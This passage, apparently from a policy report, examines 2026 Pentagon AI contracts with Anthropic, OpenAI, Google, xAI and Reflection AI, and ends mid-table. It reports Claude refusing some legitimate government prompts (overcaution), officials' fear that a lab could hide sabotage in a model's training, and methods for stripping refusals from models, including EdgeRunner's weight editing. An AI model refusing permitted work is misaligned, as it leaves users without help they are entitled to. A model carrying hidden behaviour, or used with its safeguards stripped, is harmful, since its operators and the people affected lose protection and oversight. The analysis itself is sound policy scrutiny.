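Michael then changed his argument. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They worried that Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a future model before delivering it.

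That worry is more serious than the original one. A developer has enormous influence over a model while training it, and nobody can fully work out a finished model's behaviour from its weights. Testers cannot try every prompt, so they might miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin answered that the Pentagon already tests each model on the situations the department expects to face, and decides when to install a new one. These controls make sabotage harder but do not rule it out.

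The worry about hidden sabotage applies to every lab. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said the difference was a lack of trust in the company. A contract term cannot remove the technical risk, because a lab that agrees to "any lawful use" still trains the next model and could hide something in it. Anthropic's refusal may be evidence of what it would like to prevent, but it is poor evidence of secret sabotage, since a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and say nothing.

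A lab also can't give up this influence without giving up much of its ability to make a model safe or useful. Training a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent is closely related to training it to follow instructions or admit uncertainty. In the CDC incident, Anthropic's control over Claude led the model to refuse some prompts from officials who had a legitimate purpose, so a safety measure did obstruct a government customer. That control also let Anthropic fix the problem, working with the government and its partners so that the agency could use the model properly.

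Under the majority's reasoning, a safety measure can count as a danger to the customer. This could discourage labs from publishing their models' principles and explaining their restrictions, since doing so gives officials material for a case against them. Labs might also remove protections from government models or agree to terms they think unsafe. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

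The majority relied on the built-in restrictions together with past refusals and a live dispute about a military operation, so it did not declare all safety training dangerous. A lab that agrees with its customer on what a model should refuse, and then trains it that way, would be in a much stronger position than Anthropic. It is uncertain how a lab would fare if it wanted to keep even one restriction the customer dislikes.

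The military's reply does not depend on Anthropic acting maliciously. If a model misclassifies a lawful order as forbidden, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whatever its maker intended, and suing the maker later won't help them. Anthropic's inability to switch off an installed copy offers little reassurance, because the Pentagon also needs new versions. A supplier that objects to a war could decline to provide them, leaving the armed forces with an ageing model while their enemies get better ones. Amodei's offer to help with a move to another supplier would help less in the middle of a campaign.

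This is a good reason for an army to choose a different supplier, keep a second one ready, or insist on a model it can retrain itself, but a weaker reason to designate the first supplier a supply-chain risk. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help. Government lawyers objected that this would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not raised the point in his memo, and that ordinary rules appeared to cover subcontractors too. Both laws allow exclusion only when no milder measure is reasonably available, and letting the agreement lapse would have been a milder measure.

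## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified deployment

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's usage policies, which it can change at any time, had banned military use until two years earlier. Its founding aim as a nonprofit, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", neither requires defence work nor rules it out.

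### How the ban ended

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer included "military and warfare".

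OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix at first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules easier to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work. The company told Army Technology that it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It said the old policy had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

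This is fairly direct evidence that government work changed what a lab permits. OpenAI was working with a Pentagon agency on a project that fitted badly with its rule against military use, and it then changed the rule. But an exception for defensive software would have been enough for that project, and OpenAI removed the whole category of military use from its list of banned uses.

According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, several OpenAI employees said the Pentagon had used the company's models in 2023, while the ban was still in force, through Microsoft, which had a Pentagon contract and a licence to OpenAI's technology. A partner with its own licence may sell a lab's models on different terms, so the lab's usage restrictions may not bind the partner's customers.

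Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised legality over safety, and that making weapons and waging war are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that replacing "military" with "weapons" left OpenAI free to support command systems. She said it would be disingenuous to support such systems while claiming no part in the use of weapons. Her point is strong for targeting software but much weaker for securing open-source code.

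OpenAI then gained defence and security customers. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) listed the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Treasury among OpenAI's existing clients when it signed its prototype agreement that June. OpenAI said that Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, also used its models for scientific research and "national security readiness".

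### The agreement for classified networks

OpenAI said it had avoided classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. According to thezvi, talks on the deal began on the Wednesday and ended on the Friday, and Altman later called the result "definitely rushed".

The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three excluded uses, which it calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

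The limits in the contract are narrower than the list. Its main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which is close to the phrase Hegseth had ordered officials to put in every AI contract. The limits that follow mostly refer back to existing rules. For example, the Pentagon may not let the system control autonomous weapons by itself if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause has no effect where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where the same rules already require a human's approval.

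On surveillance, the Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment and several named laws when handling private information, and not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out the same gap that Anthropic did: the law lets agencies buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI. An anonymous source quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected more broadly that the military can use OpenAI's technology for anything "technically legal".

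The rules can also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must stay within today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. The readers who helped Astral Codex Ten study the question for *All Lawful Use* doubted that existing law was enough, and pointed out that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the rules itself. According to thezvi, almost every legal opinion he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading. He thought it might hold only for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by its date, 25 January 2023. But that date is in a sentence about testing weapons, and the sentence about human control has no date, so OpenAI would have a hard time showing that the second sentence preserves a rule after the Pentagon repeals it.

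OpenAI relies more on protections outside this wording. It runs the models on cloud servers it can reach, not on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It keeps full control over its safety stack, including classifiers that check how people use the model. It also sends engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

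OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only agreement excludes them. This seems too confident, because a model in a data centre could pick targets and send them to a weapon over a network, even though it could not steer a missile that had lost its radio link. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud condition made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

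OpenAI describes the engineers as a safeguard, with safety researchers "in the loop". Under the amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained in its lawsuit, they also help government staff install and use the system. The Pentagon can place them in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. An engineer who works beside a command's staff will probably notice misuse sooner than someone in San Francisco, but may find it awkward to report colleagues they are there to help.

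The amendment has a "System Oversight" section that might explain what OpenAI can see and whom it can tell, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received for Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### The backlash and the March wording

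The timing looked bad for OpenAI, because Trump announced airstrikes on Iran less than a day after Altman posted about the deal, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent in the following days, though this doesn't show what share of users left. It also reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. A campaign called QuitGPT urged a boycott, and people protested at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and London, according to Townhall. Protesters also took models of killer robots to Capitol Hill on 6 March.

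OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the agreement and cited surveillance of Americans, according to TechRadar's *These actions are unprecedented and unlawful*. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a joint letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

Altman told staff on 2 March that OpenAI should not have rushed, and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios reported that he had asked Emil Michael to rework the deal. OpenAI published new wording that day, which bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the new wording, the Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. The earlier text had mentioned only private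 information.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the promise may not cover it, but the same officer has led both it and the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who formerly held both posts, sits on OpenAI's board. The contract is for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov, so nothing suggests that it breaks the promise.

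Brad Carson, the former congressman, called the March wording an improvement if both sides act in good faith, because it goes beyond current law. He then showed, in comments that thezvi reproduces, how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get round it:

- "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in the foreign intelligence law that the clause cites. It covers intercepting communications, so the lawyer could call the study of purchased records mere data analysis.
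- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time. A single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might be neither.
- The Pentagon "understands" the limit in a certain way, which is arguably weaker than a plain statement that the limit applies.

Carson was not predicting that the Pentagon would do this, but his reading shows that OpenAI depends on the Pentagon's good faith or on its own filters, since an outsider would rarely learn of a search.

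When Axios reported the March wording, nobody had formally signed it. An OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement contains all three red lines. The released amendment predates the March changes, so it doesn't show whether the new sentences are in force.

The protests appear to have changed the contract within three days, faster than defence money is known to have changed any of OpenAI's rules, but they did not stop its defence work. At the end of August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved a military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO staff build and run agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

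### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's request

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI deployment, including Anthropic's. The table compares the published terms of OpenAI's agreement, including the March changes, with what Anthropic wanted in the failed talks.

| Point | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most lawful uses, with two fixed exceptions | All lawful purposes, with limits that mostly refer to existing rules |
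| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance even where it is lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data about Americans | No analysis in bulk | No deliberate tracking or monitoring (added in March) |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where rules require human control; cloud only |
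| High-stakes automated decisions | Not one of its two restrictions | Excluded where rules require human approval |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Willing to serve them | Excluded without a new agreement |
| Enforcement | Contract terms, with no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions | Contract terms, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared engineers |

Anthropic's version is stronger on weapons because it would hold even if the Pentagon rewrote its directive. OpenAI's version excludes more kinds of use and more agencies. OpenAI also claims to have a technical means of enforcement, which Anthropic told the California court it did not have. OpenAI said that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism is unfair to Anthropic if thezvi is right that Claude Gov had its own refusals, monitoring and engineers, though Anthropic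 did train Claude Gov to refuse less.

Purchased data is the most puzzling row because, according to thezvi, Anthropic's talks finally failed over it. On a plain reading, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on Monday roughly what it had denied Anthropic on Friday. If so, officials must have been willing to let some supplier add a limit to the law, and their quarrel was at least partly with Anthropic itself. One official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Alternatively, the Pentagon may have accepted the sentence because its lawyers read it the way Carson's imaginary lawyer does. The public evidence doesn't decide between these explanations, and both may be true.

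Jeremy Lewin, another US official, gave a simpler account in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, which referred to existing law and included some agreed safety mechanisms. He was describing the original deal, so his account fits the published text of 27 February better than the March version.

The enforcement arrangement is also odd. Michael had told a court that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, yet OpenAI says it can update its filters while the military is using its models, which would make interference easier. The Pentagon may simply trust OpenAI more, or it may believe that OpenAI has no right to block a lawful request. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's talks cared so much about the words "all lawful use" because they thought that, under that phrase,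 building in refusals of lawful, safe requests would breach the contract. OpenAI, however, seems to expect the Pentagon to respect whatever its filters refuse. The published clauses don't settle whether OpenAI may block lawful requests.

### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 the same lawsuit produced a document that seemed to answer the question in the Pentagon's favour. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an amendment to the 2025 agreement, numbered P00003. It lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI must deliver, and defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The dispute over its status went as follows:

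1. The Pentagon released the text. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft.
2. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003 that day.
3. The Intercept asked whether the text containing the clause was final. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version.
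4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
6. Days after the withdrawal, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

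Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so someone there wanted models that rarely refuse. Nobody has established that OpenAI agreed to it. The signatures of 6 February show that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but a draft and a final text can carry the same number. The lawyer's reversal looks suspicious, but it would also make sense if OpenAI had pointed out a real mistake. Bliss's word "active" would allow for an older contract that a later one replaced, but Evans's denial would not. OpenAI or the Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed page.

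The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The project may have continued under a different definition. Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. OpenAI contradicts that in its published account, saying the Pentagon gets no "guardrails off" models. But a model can keep much of its safety training and still refuse very few of the requests that soldiers normally make.

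### How a lab makes a model refuse less

A lab can reduce refusals in roughly three ways. It can fine-tune the model on examples of useful answers to alarming questions. It can change the standing instructions that accompany every request, for instance by telling the model that its users are trained analysts. Or it can loosen or remove the filters, which are separate programs that block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Filters are the easiest to change and to restore. Refusals that come from training are part of the model itself, and new instructions may not overcome them.

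*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often general-purpose models refuse military questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and gains if buyers think general-purpose ones are unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones, and used another model to sort the responses.

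| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded, blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, before modification | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, after modification | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

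The veterans chose questions likely to be refused, so the 95 per cent refusal rate for GPT 5.2 does not apply to soldiers' questions in general. All the models in the table have newer successors, and none is a lab's special government version. Still, OpenAI's model refused far more often than the others, which makes the Pentagon's request easier to understand. A lab's reputation for safety is also a poor guide to refusal rates here, since Claude refused less often than Grok.

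Soldiers have good reasons to ask about attacks and weapons. Someone who guards a base needs to know how terrorists attack one, and a bomb disposal technician needs to know how a bomb works. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Refusing is sensible when the user is a member of the public, but a commander may lawfully need the same help. In an emergency, a refusal or a vague answer that leaves out the important part could lead to deaths.

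EdgeRunner built its own model by training a small open model from OpenAI on military material, but the new model still refused almost as often as the original. The researchers then altered its weights to make it refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. So a military buyer can get far fewer refusals with little loss of ability, at least with a small model whose weights it holds. The Pentagon can't do this to OpenAI's cloud models without OpenAI's help.

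A customer could lose more than accuracy on military tasks. A model that rarely refuses would also be more useful to a thief, a hacker, or an officer who wanted to spy on a former partner. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model that replaces some of the people who would have carried out an order may remove a chance for someone to refuse. Losing refusals would be especially serious for OpenAI, because its plan for enforcing its red lines depends on a system that can refuse. If the model answers nearly everything and the filters are not allowed to block lawful requests, OpenAI's only remaining protections against mass surveillance are the contract's wording and the engineers.

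But refusals are a clumsy safeguard. The text of a request usually isn't enough for a model to determine whether a strike is lawful, which may depend on who is in a building and what the commander knows about them. A model may refuse a medic's question about nerve agents but help with an illegal search if the request is polite. A single target for refusals doesn't distinguish between these two errors. A better contract would set separate limits on how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how often it helps with unlawful ones, and would have military lawyers write the test questions for both.

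## Google, xAI and Reflection AI: suppliers without a safety name

If a safety mission attracted defence money, labs without one should have received less. Google, xAI and Reflection AI allow a rough comparison. Google had a public rule against weapons work for almost seven years and then dropped it. xAI advertises truth-seeking more than safety. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, had not released a model to the public when the Pentagon approved the company for classified networks.

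### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video. Its drones recorded more footage than anyone could watch, and it had trouble finding people willing to watch screens all day. Software could sort the images first, for instance by skipping those of empty water and flagging one that showed a warship. Google supplied object-recognition tools. It said the work was not for offensive use and that people would review whatever the software flagged.

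The contract became public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". They argued that the armed forces could easily use the software to help fly drones or launch weapons once they had it, whatever Google intended. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year.

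Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. But in 2022 it won a share of the successor contract.

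Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for Anthropic's defence work, so people evidently don't need to run a lab with a safety mission to find it persuasive. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some Google staff, complained that the company hadn't consulted employees or the public.

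Five months later Google signed its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and in December its Gemini became the first model on the unclassified GenAI.mil. In the last days of April 2026, the press reported an agreement for classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

In February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, over 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep to the same limits as Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. They were asking for much less than the protesters of 2018, who wanted Google out of war work entirely, because Anthropic's limits allowed most military uses.

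### Why protest worked in 2018 and not later

The first protest was far larger. It drew more than 4,000 signatures, nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company. The second drew 300, under 0.2 per cent of today's workforce of about 190,000. The 300 seems to be an early count, but several times as many signatures would still be a much smaller share.

Giving up Maven also cost Google little. Executives told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some of them hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google could let it expire without breaking any promise, and losing good engineers may have seemed worse than losing the work. But by April 2026, Google had a large government cloud business to protect, and Hegseth had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplied the armed forces.

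Protesters also had fewer employers to leave for than in 2018, when an engineer who objected to military work could join a rival that did none. In July 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) observed that Silicon Valley's taboo on working with the Defense Department had fallen away, and that Meta, Amazon and Google had all begun or expanded government work in the past year. Google's managers had become less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 they dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

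The loss of alternatives probably mattered most, because it weakened the protesters' strongest leverage, the threat to resign. Even their victory in 2018 had a limited effect on the armed forces. Maven continued without Google, Palantir came to run its main software, and Claude later became part of it. Google is now among the suppliers that have replaced Claude, so it may well be back on Maven, the programme its staff made it leave.

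### xAI's award and its model's reliability

xAI was two years old when it received the same ceiling as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a week after the "MechaHitler" posts. Officials gave no reason specific to the company. Douglas Matty, who then ran CDAO, spoke in a statement quoted by Axios of using commercially available AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Another Pentagon representative told Mathews that the department wanted more experience with frontier AI.

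The equal ceilings suggest that CDAO offered every leading American lab the same package, and that xAI's model was good enough for it to count as one. This is a simpler explanation than political connections, which may have helped xAI but by July were as likely to hurt it. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had spent months in the administration cutting federal spending, and his companies had won more than $38 billion in government contracts over the years. Katie Miller, whose husband is Trump's deputy chief of staff, had gone to work for xAI. But Musk and Trump had quarrelled publicly in June, when Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's contracts.

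At the time of the award, xAI said it would build special models for national security customers, make them available in classified environments and provide engineers with security clearances. Anthropic already had such models, and OpenAI later supplied such engineers. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cites a 23 February report that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems. Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline the next day, so he already had at least one willing replacement, though not one ready to take over. Later lists of suppliers include SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI.

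Critics had good reason to doubt Grok's reliability. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its standing instructions. In July Grok imitated extremist posts on the social network X, and xAI blamed another change, which had been live for about 16 hours. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and several allies asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it was erratic and biased.

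Both failures involved the consumer version of Grok, and a copy installed on a classified network would not pick up a careless change in the same way. Still, someone at xAI had changed Grok's behaviour without permission, and the Pentagon later approved it for classified work. In the government's case against Anthropic, officials told a court that the company might secretly alter Claude's behaviour, but did not show that it ever had. Officials seem to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted their terms than about its record of controlling its own model.

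Defence officials may also have liked Grok itself. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven users had found it "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Speed is useful to someone planning an operation, but it is little evidence of accuracy. Warren asked Hegseth how the department compares the accuracy of suppliers' models.

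Hegseth welcomed Grok onto GenAI.mil in January 2026, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the announcement of its arrival to 31 August, more than seven months later. The department wanted new models within 30 days of their release. Grok and ChatGPT arrived together, so the delay may have had more to do with security approvals than with doubts about xAI.

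### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to run several companies' AI on its classified networks. The morning announcement named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, and officials added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) therefore gives the number of companies as seven, and Warren gives it as eight. The Washington Examiner treats Google's deal separately and gives six in its headline.

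OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly provide the computers that models run on. Nvidia makes chips and also publishes the Nemotron family of open models. The agreements cover networks for secret data and more highly classified systems.

Some of these "agreements" were not yet contracts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that a few companies were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or whether it was paying for them. The announcement is good evidence of access, but it doesn't belong in a total of defence funding for AI labs.

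Michael told CNBC that relying on a single partner had been "irresponsible", and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". He responded by signing up makers of closed models, makers of open models and cloud companies. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objection to "any lawful use". Both motives are plausible, since a buyer with more suppliers depends less on any one of them and can bargain harder with each.

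She complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She requested the full text and asked whether the terms were the same for all eight companies, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February. OpenAI's March wording on purchased data suggests that the Pentagon had, but without the other contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether Google or xAI obtained anything similar.

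### How Reflection AI reached classified networks

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. They want to build what they call open superintelligence, with weights that anyone can download. They present the company as an American answer to China's open models. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion from Nvidia and other investors.

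The Pentagon is most likely interested because the models are open. Michael called open models "a new effort here at the department". An army that holds a model's weights can run it on its own computers, retrain it to refuse less, and keep using it if the supplier later objects to a war. A licence could still forbid certain uses, but the company would have no practical way to see or stop them. The supplier would lose most of the influence that officials had complained about in Anthropic's case.

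A lab that hands over its weights also gives up the filters and cloud control that OpenAI relies on to enforce its limits.

This does not explain why the Pentagon chose a company that had not released a model. Warren put that question to Hegseth in July, when Reflection still had not released one. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with the president's son, Donald Trump Jr., or his representatives. Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, one of Reflection's investors. Her letter contains no evidence of such a conversation. Officials may have seen an unreleased model, or may have wanted an American supplier of open models in place before its model was ready. Nvidia's backing probably reassured them, since Nvidia was on the same list.

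Reflection is a useful comparison with Safe Superintelligence, which also aims at superintelligence and has released nothing. A lab can evidently interest a defence ministry before it has a public product. But Reflection offered a model the buyer could control, and the company is not known to have received any money.

### Calls to smaller companies

Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors were suddenly calling several small defence AI firms after Anthropic's exclusion. Andrew Markoff, chief executive of the 19-person Smack Technologies, summarised the military's message as "We want more, we want demos". EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models that refuse less often, had a similar rush of meeting requests. Second Front, which helps technology companies meet the security requirements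 of Pentagon networks, reported a "massive increase in demand" from customers and the government.

All of these accounts come from companies that benefit from looking popular, and the meetings they describe may not lead to contracts. Still, the accounts suggest that officers wanted more suppliers quickly and were willing to consider firms that train far smaller models than the frontier labs. Stone also points out that defence work can signal trust and safety to commercial clients. If so, some of a company's reputation for safety may come from having the Pentagon as a customer, which reverses the claim that such a reputation attracts the Pentagon.

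### Moving classified work off Claude

The armed forces could not immediately stop using Claude. eWeek reported that they used it in air strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban. Fortune (2026) described Claude as already widely embedded in military and national security systems.

Before another model can replace Claude in such a system, it needs approval for the classified network, and staff have to check that instructions written for Claude still produce good answers. In June officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

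On 10 September Michael told reporters about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He said everything in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The move ran slightly past the Pentagon's own 180-day limit, which had expired at the start of September.

The move away from Anthropic's models now appears to be finished. Asked about them on television on 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, answered, "It's already been replaced." Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nemotron, as now in use. Sankar did not mention Reflection. He knows Maven well but may know less about classified systems that Palantir does not run. Still, his statement fits Michael's forecast, and together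 they imply that the move took about seven months.

Sankar also said there had been no operational impact. But in June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, could no longer use Anthropic's newest model. The agency had been using an earlier version of Mythos, which reportedly has strong cyber abilities. The timing was poor because the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence against them.

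Maven seems to have suffered little lasting harm and may have improved. Michael said that users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic". He is not a neutral judge, and he may have been comparing a new model with an old one, since Anthropic probably had little chance to install a better Claude after February. Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If that is roughly right, officers would have quickly noticed much worse replacements, though the public might never have heard about the problem.

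One official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, pays for Claude at home and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's tools for the difference. GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox, and users could not build agents or connect other software to it. These limits would have slowed Claude too, so the difference does not measure the loss from giving up Claude.

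Michael's broader argument for having several suppliers is strong. He said the Pentagon would have been wrong to depend on one model even without the dispute, because the lead in the industry can change every month, or even every week. Officials feared they could not replace Claude quickly, but they did so within a year, which suggests that Anthropic's bargaining power in February was real but temporary.

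### The five labs compared

The table compares Reflection AI with the four labs that signed agreements in 2025. The full terms of Google's, xAI's and Reflection's contracts for classified use remain unpublished.

| Lab | Stated mission | Restrictions on military use | 2025 ceiling | Classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The most capable AI should also be the safest | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous weapons | $200 million | Through Palantir from November 2024; apparently replaced by October 2026 |
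| OpenAI | Artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity | Three red lines, mostly tied to existing rules; cloud only | $200 million | Agreed in February 2026 |
| Google | Organise the world's information | Dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025 | $200 million | Agreement reported in April 2026 |
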